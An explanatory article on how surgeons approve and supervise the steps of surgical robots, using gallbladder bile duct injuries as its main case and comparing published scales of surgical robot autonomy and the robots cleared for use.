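# Step-by-step approval and levels of autonomy in surgical robots

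## Why does it matter that a cut cannot be undone?

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments in or on a patient's body. Most make no decisions: the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controls, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient. Engineers call this teleoperation. The best-known example is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. Apte, in *Frontiers of Robotic Surgery*, counts more than 12 million operations with it by May 2023.

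Other robots do part of the work on their own. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) uses the term autonomy whenever an intelligent robotic system completes part or all of a task. Researchers sort the many systems that fit this broad description by level, usually from 0 to 5. Some autonomous systems are on the market, but according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), autonomy in operations on soft organs is still largely confined to university laboratories.

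In supervised autonomy, a robot plans and acts while a person approves, watches and can take over. The designer has to choose the approval points, where the robot must wait for a person to say yes before it continues. Each one takes time and attention, so the designer cannot put one before every movement. A natural guide to placing them is whether the surgeon could undo the step that follows.

### Taking out a gallbladder

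Surgeons use robots like the da Vinci for keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy. The surgeon makes a few small cuts, rather than one long enough for both hands, and passes a camera and thin instruments through them. Patients recover faster, but without a robot the surgeon sees a flat picture, the instruments have no wrist, and the surgeon's hand must move up to send the tip down. A robot restores depth perception and wrist movement, and it filters out tremor.

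Gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, is the standard example. The share of these operations done by keyhole surgery rose from less than 10% in 1990 to more than 80% by the early 2000s, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*. Surgeons in the United States now do 750,000 to 1 million keyhole gallbladder removals a year (Peregrin, 2025, *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury*).

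The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Bile runs from the liver to the bowel through one main channel, whose upper part is the common hepatic duct and whose lower part is the common bile duct. A short side branch, the cystic duct, connects the gallbladder to this channel, and the cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon must cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery and leave the main channel intact.

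A procedure is the whole operation, such as removing the gallbladder. It consists of steps, each with its own goal: exposing the duct and the artery by clearing away the fat and fibrous tissue around them, closing both with small clips, cutting them, and freeing the gallbladder from the liver. Each step consists of single motions, such as opening the jaws of a clip applier or moving it forward a centimetre. It makes sense to ask the surgeon to approve each step, because motions are too many and too small to approve one by one, and a single approval for the whole procedure would leave almost everything undecided.

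### What the surgeon can take back

Some surgical actions are easily reversed. A surgeon who points the camera the wrong way can point it back, and many of the mistakes a robot makes when handling tissue can also be corrected. The robot described in *SRT-H* (2025), which clipped and cut the ducts of pig gallbladders, sometimes missed its grasp or aimed a clip at two tubes at once, then corrected itself and continued.

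Other actions can be reversed but can still leave damage. A misplaced needle can be taken out, but it leaves a hole. A clip can be removed from the wrong duct, but it may have damaged the duct wall by squeezing it.

Cutting a duct, milling away bone and burning tissue are permanent. A surgeon can often repair part of the harm, for instance by sewing a loop of bowel to what remains of a severed bile duct, but that is a second operation and leaves the patient's anatomy different from what it was before the first.

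Whether an action is permanent is a separate question from how much harm it can do. A robot that harvests hair for a transplant permanently removes each follicle from its place, but if it harvests one badly, the patient loses one hair. A clamp on a large artery can be removed in a second, but if it stays on too long, the tissue beyond it dies and the action is no longer reversible.

Surgery consists largely of intended permanent acts, so a cut is not a mistake just because it is permanent. The scissors close in the same way whether they are cutting the cystic duct, as the operation requires, or the common bile duct, which would be a serious injury.

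### The mistake comes before the cut

The reasons surgeons cut the wrong duct are unusually well documented. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) reviewed the records of 252 patients with major injuries, including 22 unedited videotapes of the operations. They classified each error as one of perception, knowledge or decision-making, or technical skill. Misperception was the primary cause in 97% of cases, and poor technical skill in 3%.

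In the most common type, 61% of the injuries, the surgeon cut the common bile duct deliberately, believing it to be the cystic duct. In the videotapes, tissue holds the neck of the gallbladder against the main bile duct and hides the short cystic duct. When the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, the common bile duct appears to run straight into it, as the cystic duct should. Clearing the duct strengthens the illusion, because the cleared duct moves with the gallbladder and looks even more like the cystic duct. The surgeon then clips and cuts it, often quite neatly. Way and colleagues judged that the surgeons in the videotapes had operated with adequate skill.

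The decisive error therefore happens some minutes before the cut. Until the clip goes on, it is only a wrong belief that a second look could correct without harm, but the cut makes it final. A supervisor who checked only the cutting itself, such as whether the scissors were straight and the duct was fully between the blades, would have found nothing to object to.

Even after the cut, surgeons finished 188 of the 252 operations (75%) without suspecting an injury. They recognised the other 64 injuries during the operation, 15 of them early enough to limit the damage. Way and colleagues attribute the failure to notice injuries partly to confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against a judgement one has already made. Surgeons who found an unexpected extra duct usually took it for a harmless anatomical variant.

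Sixty of the patients had a routine cholangiogram, an X-ray of the bile ducts taken during the operation after an injection of dye. The injury was visible in 43 of these images, but surgeons read only nine of the 43 correctly. Another 18 patients had a cholangiogram because the surgeon already suspected something, and in 17 of them the surgeon found the injury. The series contains only injured patients, so it leaves out every operation in which a routine X-ray stopped the surgeon in time, and nine in 43 does not measure how well surgeons read these images in general. The surgeons who suspected a problem also had other clues. Even so, seeing the evidence was plainly not enough for most of the surgeons who had no prior suspicion.

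### The critical view of safety

Surgeons have a check for exactly this moment, the critical view of safety. SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, guidance from an American society of keyhole surgeons, sets three conditions:

- The surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the lower edge of the liver.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is off the liver, so that the surface it was attached to is visible.
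- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

SAGES also suggests that surgeons pause briefly before clipping or cutting any duct, to confirm the view from the front and from behind. L. Michael Brunt, who chaired the society's task force on safe gallbladder surgery, told Peregrin that surgeons should pause more often before taking a step they cannot undo.

Two of the three conditions for the critical view of safety require dissection, which produces new evidence about the anatomy. If the surgeon has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct, clearing the triangle and lifting the gallbladder off the liver should uncover a third structure or an attachment in the wrong place. This is a stronger check than asking the surgeon whether they are sure. Inflammation sometimes makes the view impossible to reach, and SAGES treats that as a warning in itself. The surgeon should then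 stop short of the dangerous area and finish differently, for example by removing only part of the gallbladder, draining it through a tube or changing to open surgery.

It is hard to show whether checking for the critical view prevents injuries. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies with 6.5 million operations and 18,259 injuries, and found no statistical link between the critical view and fewer injuries. But very little of that data addresses this question. Two of the review's studies on the critical view had too few injuries to compare. In a third, only 12.4% of the operation notes described the view correctly, and in a survey of 446 surgeons, only 21.8% could name its elements. It is therefore difficult to tell whether the check fails to prevent injuries or surgeons do not really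 carry it out.

The GlobalSurg Collaborative (2026), in *Safety and equity in scaling minimally invasive surgery worldwide in 109 countries*, reports more encouraging figures from 52,187 patients. Surgeons recorded a pause for the critical view in 50.9% of operations, and in the keyhole cases the odds of a complication specific to the procedure were 13% lower with the pause than without it. Hospitals that pause may also be careful in other ways that lower the odds. Another result points in that direction, because the odds were 37% higher where nobody could say whether there had been a pause than where there had definitely been none, and no effect of pausing can explain that difference.

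A randomised trial would settle whether the critical view reduces injuries, but SAGES expects that nobody will ever run a definitive one because the injuries are too rare. To detect a fall from 3 injuries per 1,000 operations to 1.5, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial would need about 15,600 patients in each arm. For now, the case for the critical view rests mostly on how the errors happen.

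### How often it goes wrong

SAGES puts the rate of bile duct injury at about 3 per 1,000 operations. *30-day Morbidity and Mortality after Cholecystectomy for Benign Gallbladder Disease (AMBROSE)* (Wong, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2024) followed 21,706 patients in 57 countries who had their gallbladders out in the first half of 2022. Forty-eight of them (0.2%) had a severe injury, and 278 (1.3%) had a lesser bile leak. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives the most recent range for major injuries, 0.15% to 0.36%. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports a rate of 0.3% for emergency operations and 0.1% for planned ones, as one would expect if inflamed tissue hides the anatomy.

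These rates are low, but the operation is very common. At 2 to 3 injuries per 1,000, about 1,500 to 2,250 Americans a year suffer a bile duct injury, even on the lower count of operations. They may need repeated interventions and hospital visits, and Peregrin cites mortality as high as 20.8%.

Teleoperated robots have not lowered the rate of bile duct injury. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 737,908 older Americans and found injuries that needed surgical repair in 0.72% of robot-assisted operations, against 0.23% of ordinary keyhole ones. The robot's defenders say surgeons use it on the hardest cases, but this does not explain the gap well, since the lowest-risk third of robot patients had a higher injury rate (0.47%) than the highest-risk third of keyhole patients (0.33%).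 Inexperience with the machine is a likelier explanation, because *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, reports rates of 0.0% to 0.1% among practised operators. The robot's steadier movements help with manual skill, which was at fault in 3% of Way and colleagues' cases, but they do not help the surgeon tell one duct from another.

### Six ways to keep a person in charge

Once a robot can do a step by itself, a surgeon can stay in control of it in several ways. These differ most in what happens when the surgeon does nothing.

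| Form of control | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | Guides every movement, as in teleoperation | The instruments stay where they are |
| Held button | Keeps a button or pedal pressed while the robot moves by itself | The robot stops |
| Starting a task | Chooses a task and sets it going | The task never starts, but once started it runs to its end |
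| Plan approval | Says yes once to a whole planned sequence | The sequence never starts, but after the yes all of it runs |
| Step-level confirmation | Says yes before each step, or before each step of a chosen kind | The robot stays at the approval point |
| Veto | Watches, and objects if something looks wrong | The robot goes on |

Real systems combine these approaches. Apte describes a dental robot, Yomi. The dentist first plans the implant on a scan, then moves the drill by hand while the robot's arm holds it and keeps the hand from straying off the plan. A gallbladder robot could let the surgeon veto its actions while it moves the camera and clears fat, but ask for confirmation before it clips and again before it cuts.

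A veto depends on the response window, the time a supervisor has to notice an error and stop the robot before harm is done. For a camera movement, the window hardly matters because a late objection wastes only a few seconds. For scissors around a duct, the window ends when the blades close. Step-level confirmation removes this time pressure because the robot stays still for as long as the surgeon wants to look. Confirmation alone would not have saved most of the patients in Way and colleagues' series, because their surgeons had all the time they wanted but were looking at the wrong duct and would have approved the cut.

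## What do the levels of surgical autonomy measure?

Engineers and regulators often assign a surgical robot a level of autonomy, which measures how much of the deciding and doing it takes over from the surgeon, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (everything). Several versions of the scale are in use, and a robot's level sometimes depends on which one is used.

### The six levels

The scale comes from *Medical robotics*, a two-page editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017). They noted that the car industry already had defined levels of driving automation, while medical robotics had none. They offered six levels as one possible framework, to start a discussion. The table sorts their descriptions by who proposes an action, who chooses it, who carries it out and who monitors it.

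| Level | Proposes | Chooses | Carries out | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, whose movements the robot copies | Surgeon |
| 1: Robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with mechanical guidance from the robot | Surgeon |
| 2: Task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, for one task that the surgeon starts | Surgeon, who steps in as needed |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon, who selects or approves a strategy | Robot | Mostly the robot |
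| 4: High autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot, with a doctor supervising |
| 5: Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

Yang and colleagues wrote only a few sentences about each level and did not use these four columns, so some of the cells are interpretations. The last column is the least certain. The surgeon's oversight does not decrease steadily as the level rises. At Level 2 the surgeon watches the robot and intervenes when necessary. At Level 3 the robot can work without close oversight, but at Level 4 a qualified doctor supervises it, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee.

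Between Level 1 and Level 2, the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. At Level 1 the surgeon guides the instrument the whole time, though the robot may hold it back from a forbidden area. At Level 2 the surgeon gives an instruction and the robot carries it out. In the editorial's example, the surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it.

Approval distinguishes Level 3. The robot generates strategies for the task, and a person either selects one or approves the robot's choice. The surgeon has to judge a proposal but no longer has to work out how to do the task. At Level 4, the robot makes medical decisions itself. Level 5 is a robotic surgeon that needs no human, which Yang and colleagues considered science fiction.

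Even the editorial does not apply the approval test consistently. One of its Level 3 examples is a powered artificial leg that senses when the wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention or approval.

### Four functions instead of one number

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical devices, took a more analytical approach in the same year. Its technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), better known as IEC/TR 60601-4-1, is non-binding guidance meant to help manufacturers manage the risks of devices that have some autonomy.

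The technical report splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. When clipping the cystic duct, for example, generating means working out where the clips could go, selecting means choosing one of those places, executing means applying the clips, and monitoring means tracking the tissue and instruments throughout.

A person or a machine can perform each of the four functions, which gives sixteen combinations, not counting those where they share a function. The IEC gives three methods for deriving a degree of autonomy from how the functions are divided. The descriptive method sorts the divisions of labour into ten degrees, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The binary method records each function as human or machine, and the weighted method scores each function separately.

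Under this scheme, when a robot needs approval to act, it generates the options and executes the chosen one, and the surgeon selects. If the robot displays three possible positions for a clip, the surgeon chooses among them, but if it displays only one, the surgeon can select only yes or no. The four functions also separate approving an action beforehand from monitoring it while it happens, two jobs that people tend to lump together as supervision.

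The working group behind the technical report had hoped that autonomy would distinguish medical robots from other medical equipment, but it found that plenty of ordinary equipment has some autonomy too. One of the report's worked examples is the automated external defibrillator, which analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm.

### Three later versions of the scale

Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, kept the six levels and distinguished Level 2 from Level 3 more sharply. A Level 2 robot cannot set any part of the plan, so the surgeon must supply all the information it needs. A Level 3 robot extracts that information from its own images, plans the task, and updates the plan as it works, though a person still approves the strategy.

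This line follows from a distinction between automatic and autonomous behaviour. An automatic machine makes small, predictable adjustments and fails if conditions change too much, whereas an autonomous one makes a new plan.

Tamás Haidegger, a robotics engineer in Budapest, wanted a scale that would fit international standards. *Level of Autonomy for surgical robotics* (2019) presents his scale as a response to the lack of benchmarks and standards, which he saw as a major barrier to autonomous surgical robots. His levels depend largely on how much of the operation the robot completes. A Level 2 robot completes certain tasks, such as closing a wound. A Level 3 robot completes a large section of the procedure and makes minor decisions. A Level 4 robot carries out the whole procedure from a plan that a person has approved. Haidegger calls Level 3 "supervised autonomy", although a surgeon also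 supervises the robot at Level 2.

The most recent of the three is Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics, or LASR. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) built it from the earlier schemes and surgeons' comments in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, to classify the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale. They criticise the IEC technical report for covering only technical metrics and leaving out how people and robots interact. That seems unfair, because the IEC document has passages on the operator's situational awareness, reaction time and ability to detect the machine's errors.

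| Scheme | Level of the da Vinci | What makes a robot Level 3 | Where a person approves the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0 | It generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one | Level 3 |
| Attanasio and colleagues | 0 | It plans a task from what it perceives and updates the plan | Level 3 |
| Haidegger | 1 | It completes a large section of the procedure under supervision | Level 4 |
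| LASR | 1 | It proposes strategies for the individual patient, which the surgeon selects or revises | Levels 3 and 4 |

The reviews disagree about the da Vinci only because they define Level 0 differently. Lee and colleagues reserve it for operations without any robot, so a teleoperated robot has to be Level 1. Attanasio and colleagues wrote that commercial surgical robots were still at Level 0, and Lee and colleagues later found most of them at Level 1. A reader comparing the two reviews could mistake this for progress, although both describe robots that the surgeon controls throughout.

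The disagreement about Level 3 is more serious, and robots that cut bone are an example. The TSolution One plans a knee or hip operation from the patient's anatomy, then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 3 because it generates a plan for the individual patient. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, puts robotic bone milling at Level 4 because the robot makes the sequence of cuts by itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. Haidegger's example of Level 2 is image-guided bone drilling, which is at least similar to milling.

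Definitions also change as authors repeat them. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, from January 2026, uses LASR but describes Level 3 as a robot performing entire tasks under a surgeon's oversight. It does not mention selecting or approving a plan. It also says that the cleared Level 3 robots can perform tasks such as suturing, but the three robots that Lee and colleagues put at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair.

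### One suturing robot under each scheme

STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, is a research robot that sews bowel. Small changes in how such a robot works with the surgeon can change its level. Consider three versions:

- The surgeon marks the line to sew along. The robot works out where each stitch goes and sews while the surgeon watches.
- The robot examines the tissue and proposes several complete stitching plans. The surgeon picks one, and the robot sews, adjusting the plan if the tissue moves.
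- The robot does the same, but shows only the plan it considers best and waits for the surgeon to say yes.

| Scheme | Surgeon marks the line | Surgeon picks one of several plans | Surgeon approves a single plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Attanasio and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Haidegger | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| LASR | 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 |

Yang and colleagues cite an early study of the first version of STAR as their example of Level 2. Attanasio and colleagues also rate that version Level 2, because the surgeon has to define the outline of the suture. They would rate it Level 3 if it found the stitching points and worked out the stitch lengths from live images.

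Planning does not affect a robot's level on Haidegger's scale. A robot that closes one wound has completed one task, not a large section of a procedure, however well it planned the stitches.

The third version is hard to classify under LASR. A Level 3 robot proposes strategies for the surgeon to select from or revise, while a Level 4 robot selects the best plan itself and carries it out once the surgeon approves. Under a literal reading, removing the alternatives from the screen would raise the robot from Level 3 to Level 4. A Level 4 robot should also be able to finish the procedure without help, so a robot that only sews may not qualify, but the definition does not specify how much of an operation counts as a procedure.

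The IEC functions describe the second version clearly. The robot generates and executes, the surgeon selects, and both monitor. The functions describe the first version less clearly, because the surgeon selects the line but the robot selects the position of every stitch without the surgeon's approval. Whether the surgeon or the robot does the selecting therefore depends on whether the option is a whole seam or a single stitch. Even when autonomy is split into functions, it is still necessary to specify which decisions are meant.

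### Level 3 means something else in a car

The surgical levels come from SAE J3016, an American engineering society's standard for automated driving. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* (Gültekin, Karabük and Köse, 2021) summarises the driving levels by what the driver can stop doing. At Level 2 drivers can take their hands off the wheel, at Level 3 they can take their eyes off the road, and at Level 4 they can sleep.

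A driver in a Level 3 car does not have to watch the road but must take over when the car signals that it has met something it cannot handle. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, a Level 3 surgical robot needs a person's approval before it acts. The definition does not require the robot to seek approval again if the operation starts to go wrong.

A surgeon who knows the levels from cars might therefore expect a Level 3 robot to give a warning when it encounters a problem, but surgical schemes differ on whether it should. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) expects a robot at Level 3 or above to recognise an unexpected event and either deal with it or hand over to the surgeon. In LASR, only the Level 4 description mentions the robot asking the surgeon to take over.

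Handing control to a person is also harder in an operation than on a road. If a driver does not respond, the car can usually slow down and stop, but a patient with a bleeding artery is still in danger after the robot stops. Haidegger's Level 4 therefore requires the robot to be able to complete the task even if the person does not respond to its request.

### What one number leaves out

LASR classifies each robot by its highest capability, which may have little to do with the act that matters in an operation. Lee and colleagues put Senhance, a robot for keyhole surgery, at Level 2 and list automated camera control among its key features. But the surgeon still teleoperates the instruments, so cutting a duct with Senhance is as much the surgeon's own act as cutting it with the da Vinci, which is at Level 1.

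A robot can also change levels during a procedure. Attanasio and colleagues describe a magnetically guided device for examining the bowel. The doctor normally steers it while the system constrains its motion, which is Level 1. When the doctor wants to look backwards, an algorithm takes over and bends the tip, which is Level 2. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review from October 2026, notes that surgical autonomy is rarely a property of a whole procedure and that researchers increasingly assess it for each task or subtask.

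This criticism applies more to how people use the levels than to the levels themselves, since a manufacturer could give the camera one level and the scissors another. But the levels can be coarse even for a single task. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (July 2026), Level 2 dental robots include some that start drilling only after the dentist has positioned the arm in the patient's mouth, and others that move the arm into position themselves.

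A deeper problem is that the levels don't measure risk, which better labelling would not fix. On LASR, a robot that harvests hair is at Level 3 and the da Vinci is at Level 1, although a mistake with the da Vinci can do far more harm. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk ultimately depends on the procedure. A 2026 scheme for dental AI, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, treats risk as partly independent of autonomy and lists reversibility among the factors that determine risk.

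Nagy and Haidegger try to add some of the missing context by rating the complexity of the surroundings and of the task, each on a five-point scale, alongside the level of autonomy. Surroundings range from a training model to living tissue that moves and changes shape. Tasks range from moving pegs on a training board to stopping acute bleeding.

These scales measure how difficult a task is, not how dangerous it is. Debridement, the removal of dead or damaged tissue, scores 3 for task complexity, and suturing scores 4 because it requires a better understanding of the scene. A designer who placed approval points by task complexity would therefore give suturing priority over debridement, even though a surgeon can take out a bad stitch but cannot put back tissue that the robot has removed.

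The levels also do not measure how well a robot performs. Under Level 4, Attanasio and colleagues discuss an experimental robot that felt for a tumour hidden in artificial tissue, cut it out and glued the wound shut. It needed no help from an operator but removed the tumour successfully in only half of the trials.

A level does not specify when the robot should ask for approval, which is the most important omission for anyone designing approval points. Suppose that one gallbladder robot shows the surgeon a plan for the whole operation and carries it out after the surgeon approves it once. Another proposes where to place each clip and cut, and waits for an answer each time. Both generate a strategy that a person approves, so both can be Level 3 under Yang and colleagues' definition. However, only the second robot, which uses step-level confirmation instead of plan approval, gives the surgeon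 a chance to look again just before the duct is cut.

The level also does not indicate what the surgeon sees before deciding whether to approve a step. A surgeon who has mistaken one duct for another would make the wrong cut at Level 0 and would approve the same cut if the robot proposed it at Level 3.

### Rating several dimensions separately

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, propose that researchers stop relying on a single label, because it can hide important differences between systems. They would report four things about any clinical robot:

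- what the robot can sense, plan or carry out
- what its AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the work can proceed without continuous human input
- who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and is accountable for it

Under the last item, a report would state separately whether dangerous actions need approval. Two robots with identical hardware and software could differ in whether a surgeon must approve a cut beforehand, and their reports would show the difference. Wu and colleagues also want studies to state the boundaries of the task, how often people intervened and what makes the robot stop or call for help. They would judge these task by task, without universal numerical cut-offs, because an interruption that is harmless in an ultrasound scan may be an emergency in surgery.

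They still sort systems into four levels of autonomy (low, assistant, task-based and high). They again place approval at a different level, making confirmation before a consequential action a criterion for assistant autonomy, the second lowest. But they rate STAR one level higher, as task-based, while noting that the surgeon selects or confirms its plan. Such a robot is easier to describe with their four dimensions than with their four levels.

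According to the dental framework, a system may be highly capable and still have little authority if a clinician has to approve everything before it acts. A scale that combines capability and authority must either rate a capable robot lower because it needs approval or ignore the need for approval.

Some researchers describe their systems by function. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) uses the four IEC functions to specify a surgical assistant at Levels 2 to 3. The AI generates options for moving the instruments, monitors the tissue and its own uncertainty, and carries out limited movements that the surgeon can override at any moment. The surgeon chooses between options at the task level, and the system makes only small choices within safety limits approved in advance. This description is much more informative than "Level 2 to 3", but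 the designer still has to decide which choices count as small. That is not obvious when a clip has to be placed a few millimetres from the main bile duct.

*The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery and training from October 2026, calls for a declaration, for each automated function, of the conditions under which the function works, how it can fail, how it hands over control, who can override it and who is responsible for supervising it. A surgeon could use such a list in the operating room. But the list would be long and would differ for every function of every robot, so it would be of little help to someone comparing fifty machines.

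### What a single scale is good for

Defenders of the levels want a scale mainly for comparing machines. Yang and colleagues knew that medical robots vary more than cars do. They called the range of tasks, surroundings and risks practically limitless, and warned that a Level 3 robot in the home and one in the operating room could raise quite different problems. They saw general categories as an important first step for this reason. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, from July 2026, still uses the six levels as its framework.

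Lee and colleagues argue that regulators, manufacturers and medical societies need a common baseline, and their own study shows why. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every cleared system. Lee and colleagues classified the cleared robots on a crude scale and found that this description was no longer accurate, because several robots carry out tasks by themselves and a few also draw up the plan.

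*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (August 2026) keeps the six levels as a reference for regulators and engineers, but calls for a scorecard covering several domains to evaluate how well and how safely a robot performs.

The levels may also come to matter in law. The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, would be practising medicine. One solution they mention is for the FDA to certify the robot's design and the medical profession to license the robot, much as it licenses surgeons. Robots at these levels might also have to go through the FDA's strictest approval process. Yang and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which bringing a device to market through that process cost $94 million on average, compared with $31 million through the usual one.

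With that much money at stake, the border between Levels 3 and 4 would have to be clear. LASR leaves it unclear, since a manufacturer could argue that its robot belongs at Level 3 simply because it shows the surgeon a second plan beside the one it recommends.

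## What must surgeons confirm with the robots already in hospitals?

Most surgical robots in hospitals never ask for approval, because the surgeon guides them the whole time. Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases for robots with a clearance since 2015. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots, of which 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. One researcher did the screening, so the total could be slightly off, but robots that act by themselves would still be a small minority. There are seven of them:

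| Robot | Level | What it does by itself | First US clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera in keyhole surgery | 2017 |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes set movements that help steer instruments through blood vessels | 2012 |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet | 2017 |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements in knee surgery | 2023 |
| Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide | 2011 |
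| TSolution One | 3 | Mills bone for knee and hip implants from a plan for the individual patient | 2015 |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Finds and harvests hair follicles | 2011 |

The count ends in December 2023. The best-known robots to enter the US market since then, da Vinci 5 and Versius in 2024 and Hugo in 2025, are all teleoperated. The FDA (2024) also cleared a robot that cuts by itself, AquaBeam's successor HYDROS, and issued a further clearance for it about a year later (FDA, 2025).

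Lee and colleagues also left out robots sold only outside the United States, and in dentistry these are the more autonomous ones. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* lists four robots approved in China that can drill for a dental implant by themselves, three from 2021 and one from 2023. One, Yakebot, also has European approval, but none has US approval. The newest Chinese robot on the list, from 2025, is less autonomous, at Level 1.

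### Milling a knee with TSolution One

TSolution One, formerly called Robodoc, shapes the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone to fit an artificial knee. In 1992 it became the first robot in orthopaedic surgery. Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, describe how surgeons in Singapore use it.

Before the operation, a program turns a CT scan of the leg into a three-dimensional model, and the surgeon chooses the implants and positions them on the model's bones. This planning takes 15 to 20 minutes and determines every cut the robot will make.

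In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee, fixes the leg in a holder and checks that the bones are within the robot's reach. Pins through the thigh bone and shin bone then connect the patient rigidly to the robot. The next step, registration, matches the plan to the real bone. The surgeon touches a series of landmarks with a probe, and the robot uses them to calculate where the planned cuts lie. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, a 2026 study of a newer robot that works similarly, describes an extra check at this stage. The surgeon compares the registered knee with the knee in the scan, and attaches the robot only if the two agree.

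The surgeon then starts the cutter, and the robot makes all the cuts in both bones. This is plan approval in its purest form. The plan covers only the bone, however, and the robot cannot tell one kind of tissue from another, so during the milling the surgeon has to hold ligaments and other soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the robot before it reaches them.

The surgeon stops the robot by pressing a button on a hand-held control. The FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019) describes the button as mechanically latched, meaning it stays pressed until someone releases it. The robot can also interrupt itself. *Advanced surgical tool*, a review of surgical robots, mentions a movement-protection program that suspends the work and sounds an alarm. If the bone has shifted, the old registration is useless, and the robot needs two markers on the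 bone to recover registration before it can continue milling.

Surgeons could interrupt the robot but not change its plan. Liow and colleagues wanted future versions to let the surgeon modify the plan during the operation, because the alternative was to abandon the robot and finish with ordinary tools. Surgeons did this in 10% of the Singapore cases, and another hospital reported a rate of 22%. A common cause was that the knee lay outside the cutter's range. Abandoning the robot partway is also risky. One patient needed another operation 20 months later because the shin component sat too far to one side after the team had abandoned the robot. The newer robot can mill from a plan that the surgeon has revised during the operation, which makes it easier to reject the original plan.

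### Cutting the prostate with a waterjet

AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate by cutting away tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water. The surgeon plans the cut with the patient already under anaesthetic and the instruments in place, using live ultrasound. In a teaching video, Zorn (2024), in *Aquablation Treatment for Benign Prostate Hyperplasia*, goes through the sequence:

- The surgeon runs the jet briefly and checks on the ultrasound that it points the right way.
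- On a cross-section of the prostate, the surgeon sets how deep and how wide the jet will cut.
- The surgeon registers the position of the nozzle.
- On a lengthwise view, the surgeon marks the landmarks, including the bladder neck and the point where treatment starts. The software suggests a contour, and the surgeon moves its depth markers where necessary.
- The surgeon presses a foot pedal, and the robot follows the contour.

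Zorn considers the lengthwise plan one of the most important steps. It has to protect a small mound of tissue called the verumontanum, where the ejaculatory ducts open. During the cut, the surgeon watches the jet on ultrasound and can raise or lower its power.

One pass with AquaBeam often does not remove enough tissue. *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia* describes an Italian group of patients in which the surgeon assessed the remaining tissue before deciding whether to make another pass. The first pass changes the shape of the prostate, so the original plan is out of date. Zorn advises surgeons to review the anatomy again and adjust the markers, which may take about a minute, before they press the pedal a second time. A second pass with AquaBeam therefore needs a new approval, whereas TSolution One has to find the same bone again after an interruption.

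The software's suggestion also makes AquaBeam's level look doubtful. Lee and colleagues rate it one level below TSolution One, which they say generates the plan. But in Liow and colleagues' account of TSolution One, the surgeon positions the implants, while in Zorn's account of AquaBeam, the software draws a contour for the surgeon to correct.

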